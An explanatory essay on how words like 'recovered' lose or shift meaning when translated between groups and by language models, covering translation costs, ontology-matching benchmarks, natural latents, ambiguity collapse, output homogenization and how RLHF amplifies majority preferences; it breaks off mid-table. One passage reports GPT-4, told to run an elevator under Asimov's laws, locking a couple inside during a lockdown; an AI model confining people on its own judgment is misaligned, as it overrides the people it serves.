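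The ward does best with one word for A and another for everything else. Its reports then take an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 checks. The clinic gets the same average with one word for D and another for everything else. If they have to share a code, they do best by splitting the states into two pairs, and every report then takes two checks.

| Code | Ward | Clinic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
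| Each group's own best code | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Common code of two pairs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The ward's code for everyone | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Suppose 20% of reports go to the other group, and each of these takes the usual 1.6 checks plus the work of translation. If a translation takes as much work as 5 checks, local codes average 1.6 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 checks per report, more than the common code's 2. If it takes as much work as 1 check, local codes average 1.8, less than the common code. The two are equal when a translation takes as much work as 2 checks. This break-even point rises to 8 checks if only 5% of reports go to the other group, and falls to 0.8 if half of them do.

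The cost of a translation includes the harm from mistakes. If the translator charges 0.5 and gets 5% of reports wrong, and each mistake does as much harm as 30 wasted checks, a translation costs 0.5 + 0.05 × 30 = 2, exactly the break-even point. Errors account for three-quarters of that. Even a free translator would have to keep errors below 6.7% to beat the common code. If each mistake did as much harm as 300 wasted checks, for instance because a patient went home too early, the limit for a free translator would be 0.67%.

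A common code can be better on average and still make more work for one group. If the ward sent 90% of the reports, the common code needing the fewest checks would be the ward's own, at an average of 1.72 per report. That is better than local codes with a translation cost of 2, but the clinic's staff would need 2.8 checks for each of their reports instead of 1.6.

The conflict also depends heavily on the limit of two words. With three, both groups could use one word for A, one for D and one for B or C. Each group would then need 1.2 checks per report, as few as with any three-word code of its own. It makes sense to check whether one more word would resolve the conflict before adding a translator or forcing two groups to share a definition. For example, "recovered" could be split into "wound closed" and "function restored".

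### Language models as translators

Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that language models make translation between services much cheaper. Connecting two services with different data formats used to take weeks of engineering. A model can read descriptions of both formats, infer which fields correspond and write reusable conversion code. If a service offers no interface for other programs, an AI agent can operate its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test of such tasks, agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. Marro and Torr welcome cheaper translation mainly because large platforms keep their formats closed to stop customers from leaving.

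A high score on WebArena shows that an agent can finish tasks on a website, but it isn't evidence that a word keeps its meaning when it moves between databases. Marro and Torr acknowledge that models can invent mappings or drop important fields, silently corrupting data. To critics who would rather rely on formally verified ontologies, they reply that these take a long time to agree on and need experts to build, so services should use established ones where possible and let models fill the gaps. That seems sensible. In the hospital example, though, a model that translated for free would remove the fee of 0.5 but not the error cost of 1.5. A model could also draft all 1,225 mappings between fifty vocabularies, but somebody would still have to check them, so a hub keeps much of its advantage.

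How often models get mappings right varies enormously. Babaei Giglou, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *OntoAligner-Ensemble*, tested three small models on eight standard tasks and compared them with specialist matching programs. Precision is the percentage of proposed matches that are correct, and recall is the percentage of known matches that the program finds. Results for one of the models, GPT-5.4-Nano, on five of the tasks were:

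| Task | Known matches | GPT-5.4-Nano: precision | GPT-5.4-Nano: recall | Specialist program: precision | Specialist program: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and zooplankton | 15 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| Mouse and human anatomy | 1,516 | 87.0% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| Diseases | 355 | 48.6% | 75.7% | 60.1% | 61.0% |
| Materials science | 302 | 55.0% | 27.1% | 75.6% | 21.9% |
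| "Text", including relations other than equivalence | 762 | 41.7% | 8.9% | 43.7% | 7.3% |

On six of the eight tasks, all three language models found more of the known matches than the specialist program did, but they often returned more false matches too. A majority vote among the three models gave the best or joint best balance of precision and recall on four tasks. On the "Text" task, every method found fewer than 10% of the matches.

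These were small, cheap models, and the best ones available in late 2026 would probably do better. *OntologyAligner* (2026), for example, uses a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the similar task of linking phrases about diseases and organisms to standard terms. The model chooses from 20 candidates returned by a search step, so even a perfect model would miss any term the search didn't find.

The software that Babaei Giglou and colleagues tested reports only whether two terms match. It could link the surgeon's "recovered" to the physiotherapist's but could not record that one is broader, even with a better model. Overstated matches seem to be common. Rovai used a conventional matching program rather than a language model, and 56 of its 90 proposed matches were stronger than the two ontologies supported. Even in the human-reviewed set, 35 of 94 matches were too strong.

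Translation is harder when vocabularies divide things differently. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) describes this problem for the medical vocabularies MeSH and SNOMED CT. SNOMED CT is more finely divided, so the correct links are often many-to-many, and a program that looks for the single best match for each term will miss some of them.

None of these percentages can be used directly in the hospital calculation, because the limit there was 5% of *reports*. A wrong match for "recovered" could affect nearly every file shared between groups, while one for a rare term may never affect a patient. To estimate the cost of translation, the hospital would have to test the model on its own reports.

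### Which concepts are sure to translate?

Tests like these measure how often translation succeeds. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when one agent can be certain that its concept translates into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, called a latent, and the two latents may be quite different. Alice wants a guarantee that, whichever latent Bob uses, anyone who knows its value can work out the value of hers.

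Both latents have to satisfy mediation, which means that once you know the latent's value, learning *X*₁ doesn't help you predict *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ), where Λ is the latent. Alice gets her guarantee if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that you can work out its value from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

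Temperature is the standard example. In a closed container of gas at equilibrium, you can measure the temperature from either of two well-separated portions, so it is redundant. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the detailed motion of the molecules in the other, so it also mediates.

The proof uses the fact that Bob's latent accounts for everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common. Alice's latent is one of those things, since either observation reveals it, so Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, if Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, this must hold even when Bob uses *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore follow from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

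The result still holds approximately when the conditions are slightly violated. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side unless the coin is almost fair. Given one batch's majority, the remaining uncertainty about the other's averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

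A detailed description of a wound is probably close to a natural latent. A surgeon who examines the wound on Monday and a nurse who examines it on Tuesday could each write nearly the same description, and that description would account for most of what their findings have in common.

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss evaluative words such as "fair", or "recovered" when it means "well enough". Such words may well fail both the redundancy and mediation conditions. A verdict that weighs the state of the wound against the patient's ability to climb stairs and work isn't redundant, because no single observation determines it. It doesn't mediate either. Among patients a physiotherapist calls recovered, those who climb stairs most easily will probably also lift the most, so the verdict leaves out much of what the two tests have in common. The surgeon and the physiotherapist could predict every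 test result identically and still disagree about which results are good enough.

If the conditions fail, the guarantee no longer holds, but translation may still be possible. If the clinic publishes its rule, such as two flights of stairs without holding the rail, the hospital's software can apply that rule to the test results and report the clinic's verdict accurately. The software has to update its mapping if the physiotherapists change the rule. The insurer would then know what the physiotherapists mean by "recovered", but could still refuse to pay for the treatment a patient needs to meet their standard.

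## What do language models do with contested words?

Software can apply a clinic's rule for "recovered" only if somebody has supplied the rule. People also ask language models about words that nobody has given them a rule for, and the models usually answer anyway. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals court judge, asked ChatGPT such a question.

### Is a trampoline landscaping?

One question in Newsom's insurance case was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the model answered yes without qualification and gave a tidy explanation, but other prompts produced the opposite answer.

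Courts often have to decide how ordinary readers understand a word, and judges have traditionally relied on dictionaries and their own intuition. People who favor consulting a language model argue that its answers are closer to what most people mean and that using it costs very little. They also expect it to make judges more consistent, because a judge could no longer search several dictionaries for a convenient definition. The point about dictionaries is a good one, but the contradictory answers about the trampoline suggest that a judge could instead try different prompts until one produced a convenient answer.

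Many critics reply that models are unreliable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that even a perfectly reliable model would face a problem, because the question assumes "landscaping" has one correct meaning. The word could mean improving the look of the ground, maintaining the plants on it, or altering an outdoor space in any way. A trampoline sunk into a lawn is landscaping in the last sense but hardly in the second. A judge would ordinarily compare these readings, weigh the consequences and publish reasons that other courts can criticize. A model that answers only "yes" skips those steps and presents a choice between readings as a fact about English.

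This objection is stronger against the bare yes than against consulting a model at all. A court has to reach one answer, and a judge may reasonably want to know how most people use a word. But if 60% of English speakers would call the trampoline job landscaping, a yes reports the majority correctly and leaves out the other 40%. That could change the result of an insurance case, because American courts commonly read an ambiguous policy term in favor of the policyholder, so a second reasonable meaning can decide who wins. A judge can avoid the problem by asking the model for the range of meanings. Newsom also described the consultation in a published opinion, where other lawyers could challenge it, while most people who ask a chatbot what a word covers leave no such record.

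### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the trampoline answer as a case of ambiguity collapse, because the model picked one legitimate meaning and skipped the debate over the others. They use the term for vague words as well as ambiguous ones. They accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be of any use, and object only when the choice leads to one of the harms they list.

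People and institutions often fix meanings too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ because they have so many users that any habit of interpretation spreads widely. They also suggest, more cautiously, that users treat a model's confident prose as the final answer, where they might have argued with a colleague. A court or a medical body also usually has a known procedure, named authors and some way to appeal, which a chatbot lacks.

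They sort the harms into three levels:

- Process-level harms affect the people who would otherwise have worked out the meaning. They deliberate less, learn less and lose the authority to decide. For example, a Khan Academy tutoring chatbot, answering as Gatsby, explained the green light in *The Great Gatsby* as his yearning for the past and his hope of reuniting with Daisy. That settles a question students could have puzzled over for themselves.
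- Output-level harms make the answer itself worse. Other meanings and borderline cases disappear from view, and the model's values look like neutral facts. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no hides that.
- Ecosystem-level harms build up as many people rely on the same answers. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic", its reading of the word enters their dataset and every later study that relies on it. Different models may also settle on the same reading, and people may become less able to tolerate uncertainty.

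One way a model can damage cooperation between groups is by giving a precise meaning to a word whose vagueness was holding a coalition together. The slogan "We are the 99%" was vague enough to unite people worried about debt, housing and wages. If a model turned it into a precise list of demands, some of them might discover that they had never agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite Coyle and Weller (2020), who argued that machine learning forces officials in fields such as criminal justice to state exactly what they want to achieve. Such precision can break a consensus, though citizens might reasonably prefer to see the trade-offs.

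The opposite failure is to give different users different meanings without telling them. One user asks about "equality" and reads about equal treatment, another reads about equal opportunity, and they then argue as if they meant the same thing by it. The US Army and Air Force had this problem with the word "aircraft".

If the hospital's assistant gave everyone the physiotherapists' definition of "recovered", it could wreck an agreement that the insurer had signed with a looser meaning in mind. If it instead gave each profession its own definition without saying so, a surgeon and a physiotherapist could both approve a discharge while believing different things about the patient's ankle.

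Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual and diagnostic". They collect examples but measure nothing, so they can't show how often ambiguity collapse happens or how much harm it does. Testing whether models agree can't refute their argument, because they take disagreement as a sign that each model is making a moral choice on somebody's behalf. They think agreement might be worse, since it would hide the choice. Such tests are still useful for working out which of the two group failures is more likely.

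### How alike are the answers?

The best-known evidence that models agree is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and in the main analysis 25 models answered each request 50 times. Software then converted every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A similarity score near 1 means that two texts are almost alike.

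Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced identical mottos for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These scores look high compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but the answers in those pairs were to different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a pair might combine a blurb for an invented religion with an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two people writing on the same subject would score higher. Jiang and colleagues themselves caution that the random pairs only give a sense of the scale.

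Schaeffer and colleagues made a fairer comparison using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In one of the Hivemind tests, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, which is two to three times the share. The models do converge, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

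A worse problem for contested words is that two sentences can contradict each other and still get a high similarity score. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found a similarity of 0.94 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added. Presumably "the patient has recovered" and "the patient has not recovered" would also score as almost identical, although the difference could determine whether the patient is sent home.

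Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked each model 50 times for a metaphor about time, then had another model label the comparisons in each answer. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers contained several metaphors. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models might just be reflecting human habits. The researchers ran a small pilot to collect human answers for comparison, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline.

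Most people don't need a chatbot to produce original metaphors for time. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues more generally that narrower output is not a problem in itself, since developers want models to produce less toxic and more accurate text, but that it becomes one when it reduces the range of knowledge and viewpoints available to people.

### Claims about democracy

Wright and colleagues measured that range more directly by counting claims. They had 27 models write about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims that implied each other.

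The researchers then calculated the effective number of different claims, exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. Four equally common claims count as 4, but if one makes up 85% of the total and the others 5% each, they count as about 1.8. A model therefore can't get a high score by repeating one claim thousands of times and occasionally adding something new.

By this measure, most model families became more varied over time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o. Up to 40 web pages from a Google search averaged 3,110, more than any of the 27 models. Models made more varied claims when they could draw on retrieved web pages, and larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. When the researchers applied the Hivemind's similarity measure to the same responses, most of the increase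 in variety over time disappeared. A finding that models all remain at the same low level of variety may therefore partly reflect how variety was measured.

In Wright and colleagues' study, models' rarer claims about "democracy" and "free speech" quickly become scarce but don't vanish. These are two of the four topics the researchers use to illustrate their count. The most common claims about each are broad and general, and by the fifth group the number of claims has halved. The researchers counted claims of every kind, so a statement about the history of democracy counts as much as one about what the word means. The results therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite them for, which is that models give only a few generic descriptions of the two terms while rarer but reasonable interpretations effectively disappear.

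The same study gives some evidence about whose accounts models repeat. For topics tied to a particular country, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia in five of the eight countries tested. No country showed a significant difference in the other direction. This is to be expected because the models were writing in English, but it means that even a large number of claims may not include a particular community's account.

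### Flattened groups

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models with people answering the same questions, which neither the Hivemind study nor the count of claims did. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and told four models to answer as members of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability. The questions covered subjects such as immigration and what it is like to belong to the group.

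Almost every model gave less varied answers than the real members of almost every group. When the researchers sorted 100 answers to a question into five possible positions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Models speaking as non-binary people often described how hard it was when others ignored their pronouns. Human participants' answers varied more, and one explained that they used both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, turned its answers into gibberish before their meanings became as varied as people's.

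The researchers also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the models' answers about having impaired vision were significantly closer to these outsiders' answers than to those of people with impaired vision. For non-binary people, the figure was 16 of 24. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

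All four models date from 2023, so these figures may not apply to newer models, and they concern opinions and experiences more than definitions. Still, they are a reason to be careful about preserving interpretive flexibility by telling a model to answer "as a physiotherapist". If the problem extends to professions and persists in newer models, the clinic could get an outsider's idea of what physiotherapists mean by "recovered".

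Flattening can also affect words that don't seem contested. *Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of "tree". A botanist may think of a tree as exchanging minerals and carbohydrates with fungi, while a spiritual healer may imagine trees whispering to one another. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, it drew a single trunk with symmetrical branches and no visible roots. The picture stayed much the same when they said they were from Iran. The researchers argue that starting from a different idea, such as that everything in the world is connected, can change what people see.

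They also questioned four older chatbots and concluded that other ideas of a tree can be present in the training data but stay relatively hidden. They describe this as a kind of thought experiment, and a handful of pictures is too few to show how often it happens. But a designer listing disputed words to check would probably have left out "tree".

### Five models and one principle

Models disagree much more when they have to apply a word to particular cases. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) begin with an example in which they told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple insisted on going down to the lobby. The model locked them in but later released them, reasoning that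 holding them longer would risk more harm than good. Asimov's laws do not specify whether "harm" includes a risk of infection or being locked in an elevator, so the model had to decide.

For a larger test, the researchers adapted 56 principles that Anthropic had written for its Claude models. Five open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the principles, at least two of the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. The rate of disagreement exceeded 85% for two principles, one about universal equality and fair treatment and the other requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

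Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the second result as 85% of scenarios producing disagreement about what counts as humanity's benefit. A conversation counted toward that figure if even one of the five models dissented. If every verdict was a yes or a no, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of models disagree in a four-to-one split and 6 disagree in a three-to-two split, so two models chosen at random would have disagreed in roughly 34 to 51% of conversations. That is still a lot for a principle meant to guide behavior, but if the rate was 34%, one outlying model could account for all of the disagreement.

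The wording of the principle may also have caused some of the disagreement. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets one, and two models are asked whether the reply indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. One might answer yes because the reply is helpful, and the other no because nothing in it mentions humanity. They could interpret "humanity's benefit" the same way and differ only in how they apply a principle that is irrelevant to the reply.

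He and colleagues also compared the models' ordinary verdicts with those they gave when told to read a principle narrowly or broadly. All five models leaned toward broad readings overall, but most read a rule against harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly. Broad readings entirely dominated for a rule about reducing existential risks to humanity. Telling the models how to interpret a principle generally reduced their disagreement, though people dispute whether developers should want less disagreement.

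Content moderation has a similar problem with "hate speech". Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Fasching and Lelkes (2025) and Melis and colleagues (2025), who found that models differ in their implicit definitions of the term. A platform that switched models could therefore change what its users may post without editing its rules, much as Oregon kept the label "recovered" while changing what it counted.

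### How models can be both narrow and inconsistent

Some of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from what researchers count. Jiang and colleagues average over many pairs of answers, while He and colleagues count a conversation as inconsistent if even one of five models dissents. In the time metaphors, a river appeared in 80.5% of answers, which looks like strong convergence. But if you draw five of those answers at random, the chance that all five mention a river is about 34% (0.805⁵). At least one would omit it the other 66% of the time, so even this very repetitive set of answers would usually look inconsistent by He and colleagues' standard.

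Models can also define a word the same way and apply it differently. Five models might all write that a patient has recovered when she has returned to normal health and function. Yet three might classify the warehouse worker, who is back at a desk but needs the rail on the stairs, as recovered, and two might not. Their definitions would still get high similarity scores, because none of them defines "normal". This vagueness is probably more dangerous than openly different definitions, because a designer who reads the five definitions will see nothing wrong.

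A single model can vary in this way too. The answers about the trampoline were confident each time but changed with the prompt. Someone who asked only once would have seen one narrow answer and missed the inconsistency. The hospital could therefore suffer both group failures that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. Its staff might all read the same bland definition of "recovered" and then receive different verdicts on similar patients.

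### Answers with more than one meaning

Models sometimes present alternatives. In the test of newer models, 132 of the 750 answers about time offered several metaphors, and all but one were explicit about it. Most of these answers came from five of the 15 models. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Much of the variety in this test therefore came from answers that listed several options. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also note that ChatGPT and Claude increasingly offer alternative phrasings when users ask for a rewrite.

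These examples are about style, where offering a choice is easy and harmless. They don't show that a model would offer a choice of meanings for "landscaping" or "recovered", especially when the user asks for a yes or no.

Jiang and colleagues and Wright and colleagues measured variety across repeated answers, but ambiguity collapse happens within a single answer, so their measurements can miss it. Suppose one model always replies that the warehouse worker has recovered by the surgeon's and the insurer's standards but not by the physiotherapist's. It would look extremely repetitive in the Hivemind test, even though every answer included all three meanings. Another model might pick one of the three meanings at random each time and state it as fact. It would look more varied, but each user would see only one meaning.

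To test ambiguity collapse directly, researchers would ask models questions whose answers depend on what a contested word means, then count the legitimate meanings in each answer. They would also have to check whether readers notice that there was a choice between meanings.

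## Why do models settle on one meaning?

A model can settle on one meaning of "recovered" without anyone telling it to, because several ordinary steps in building it remove disagreement. Suppose a developer shows people a question about the warehouse worker and two possible answers. Answer A is that she has recovered, because the wound has healed and she is back at work. Answer B is that she has not, because she still needs the rail on the stairs. Suppose 60% of the people prefer A and 40% prefer B. The model may give answer A almost every time by the time the hospital uses it.

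### From the labelling guide to the majority vote

Raters, the people who compare answers, follow a guide that explains what makes one answer better than another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how much the guide matters. The researchers used a set of comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. They trained a reward model, a program that scores answers, on each half and a third on both together, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the dangerous reply higher 52.4% of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time. The combined model, whose training data didn't show which meaning of "better" each rater had used, did so 25.1% of the time.

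Developers often collect several ratings of each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the individual ratings in two such datasets. Raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting cases where nobody had a strong view. In a sample of these split pairs, about a fifth of the disagreements involved a request that both answers had interpreted in a valid way. For example, one user told a model to pretend to be a database server. In one answer the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters disagreed more often about length, and some disagreements involved errors, so many of the ratings that a majority vote discards reflect something other than a valid alternative interpretation.

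A vote also exaggerates the majority. If 60% of a population prefers answer A and the developer picks five raters at random, A wins the vote about 68% of the time. The developer could avoid this by training on every rating separately, but the model may still not capture disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways, and both kinds preferred one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed. On both collections, the size of the gap between the two answers' scores was slightly worse than chance at identifying the split pairs.

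### How 60% becomes 98%

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it to imitate examples of good answers. In preference training, raters compare pairs of the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how preference training affects a minority preference.

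Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

*P*(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

The odds in favor of A are therefore e raised to the difference between the scores. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward model learns a score gap of ln(1.5), about 0.405. At this stage, the small gap accurately reflects the division among raters.

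The minority's preference disappears from the language model's answers when the developer trains the model to score as high as possible. A always scores slightly higher than B, so the model gets the highest average score by answering A every time. Xiao and colleagues point out that this would happen even if only 51% of raters preferred A.

Developers limit this effect by subtracting a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. The penalty has a weight, *β*. If training works perfectly, the final odds are

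(original odds of A) × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/*β*)

With an even start and a weight of 0.1, the gap of 0.405 becomes 4.05, and the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model gives answer A about 98% of the time. With a weight of 1, the odds stay at 1.5 and the split stays at 60/40. The result also depends on how often the original model gave answer A:

| Original share of answer A | Final share, weight 1 | Final share, weight 0.1 |
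|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% |

A heavier penalty protects the minority only if the original model was balanced. In the top row, a weight of 1 leaves the model giving answer B 73% of the time, although most raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where one side's preferences virtually disappear, "preference collapse", and they attribute much of it to the original model. When they drew pairs of answers from two small models, the models often gave one answer in the pair nearly all of the probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. They suspect that length is part of the cause, because every additional word makes a particular answer less probable. If so, some of this imbalance is between wordings rather than meanings, since a model can say that a patient has recovered in thousands of ways.

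The 98% comes from the formula, and the figure in real training can be higher or lower. A weight of 0.1 is not extreme, since Xiao and colleagues tested it and *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, treats even 0.04 as large. But a weight's effect depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight. Developers also often stop training early, which leaves the model closer to where it started. On the other hand, the penalty mostly discourages answers that the original model would rarely have given. It does much less to stop the model from dropping answers that the original gave often, as *ARMOR* (2026) found when it measured both effects in training on reasoning tasks.

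A majority vote makes the result even more lopsided. If the reward model learns from the majority vote of five raters, a 60/40 split becomes 68/32 in its training data. With even starting odds and a weight of 0.1, the odds for answer A are about 2,100 to 1.

### Training as an election

The calculation pools all the raters, but the 60% might be mostly office workers and the 40% mostly people who climb stairs at work. Siththaranjan and colleagues call information like a rater's job hidden context, because it affects the ratings but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores.

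The Borda count can pick a different answer from majority rule. Suppose raters also see an answer C, which says the patient has recovered by the surgeon's standard but not by the physiotherapist's. The 60% who prefer A rank the answers A, C, B, and the other 40% rank them C, B, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: she has recovered | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
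| B: she has not | 40% | – | 0% | 20% |
| C: it depends on the standard | 40% | 100% | – | 70% |

Answer C wins, although 60% of raters prefer A to C. If the developer had left out answer B, which is nobody's first choice, A would have beaten C by 60 to 40. Pooling preferences therefore doesn't always produce a single meaning. The outcome can depend on which answers the developer offered, and an answer that sets out several meanings can't win if no rater sees one.

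Comparisons also omit how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer Americans pay for college. Training on users' preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less. If that leaves 80% of students one unit better off and the other 20% fifty units worse off, students are on average 9.2 units worse off. The researchers prove that no method can reliably work out such averages from comparisons alone. They also warn that a model that gives strong preferences full weight might cater to whoever has the most extreme ones.

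The Pell Grant story is hypothetical, but the researchers checked the theory in a small simulation. Some options had the same value for everyone, while others were worth twice as much to half the raters and nothing to the rest. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value, which lowered the scores of the divisive options.

### Six criteria for Montreal's public spaces

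A project in Montreal shows several of these steps in a real system. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations on a model that generates images of parks, streets and squares. In workshops, 28 participants looked at pictures of existing public spaces and came up with 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. Merging similar concepts left 35, which participants ranked and refined into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

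Eighteen people then compared pairs of generated images. For each pair they saw three of the six criteria, chosen at random, and moved a slider towards the better image or left it in the middle. This produced 37,710 comparisons, 35,510 for training and 2,200 for testing. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a reward model. Each pair needed a single winner, so they took a majority vote.

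This vote was taken across each rater's own criteria, not across raters. If a rater preferred the left image for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the left image won. The training data then didn't record the conflict, even if the preference about inclusivity was by far the strongest. Training also ignored neutral ratings.

In the test, raters preferred the new model's image about 700 times and the original's about 300 times, and were neutral in about half of the comparisons. The new model drew clearer walkways and more seating, but didn't consistently include ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. It improved most on criteria with many definite ratings, such as comfort, while inclusivity and diversity received more neutral ones. The vote may have contributed to this, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect. Inclusivity is also hard to see in a picture, and participants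 said they found it more subjective.

### Flattening and ordinary abstraction

Mushkani returned to the Montreal project in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) as an example of "ontological flattening". By this he means turning contested meanings that depend on a place and its history into a fixed technical category, which people then treat as neutral and find difficult to challenge. He sets four conditions:

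- The original concept is contested, or depends on its context or history.
- The AI system fixes it as a restricted category, measure or rule for combining judgments.
- Disagreement, uncertainty or context disappears, gets treated as noise or becomes unavailable to later users.
- The people affected have no meaningful way to contest or revise the choice.

Every database simplifies, and Mushkani considers this acceptable when the simplification has a limited scope and a documented reason, the record keeps known alternatives and dissent, and affected people can appeal or ask for a revision. On this view, a hospital could use "wound closed" as a category without flattening anything, provided nobody presented it as the whole of recovery and physiotherapists could get it changed.

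The Montreal model clearly meets the first two conditions. It only partly meets the third, because the dataset kept the neutral ratings but training discarded them. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a later account of the project, explains that these ratings might indicate ambiguity or conflicting values. The fourth condition is harder to judge because participants helped choose the criteria, but Mushkani's evidence only partly shows whether they could revise them later.

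Whether the Montreal model counts as flattening also depends on which of Mushkani's standards one applies. He first writes that a diagnosis requires all four conditions, but later that abstraction becomes flattening if it erases known disagreement or denies affected people a say. The Montreal model may not meet the stricter standard, while almost any majority vote that leaves no record of dissent would meet the looser one. The stricter standard seems more useful because it separates a careless category from one that people can still correct. Mushkani, who also led the Montreal project, presents the case as an illustration, not as proof that preference training fails.

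### Imitation can narrow answers first

Another training step may remove more variety than preference training does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish its intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in content. The Think version had learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other AI models, while the Instruct version had learned from a broader mix.

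| Change in variety, as a share of the original model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
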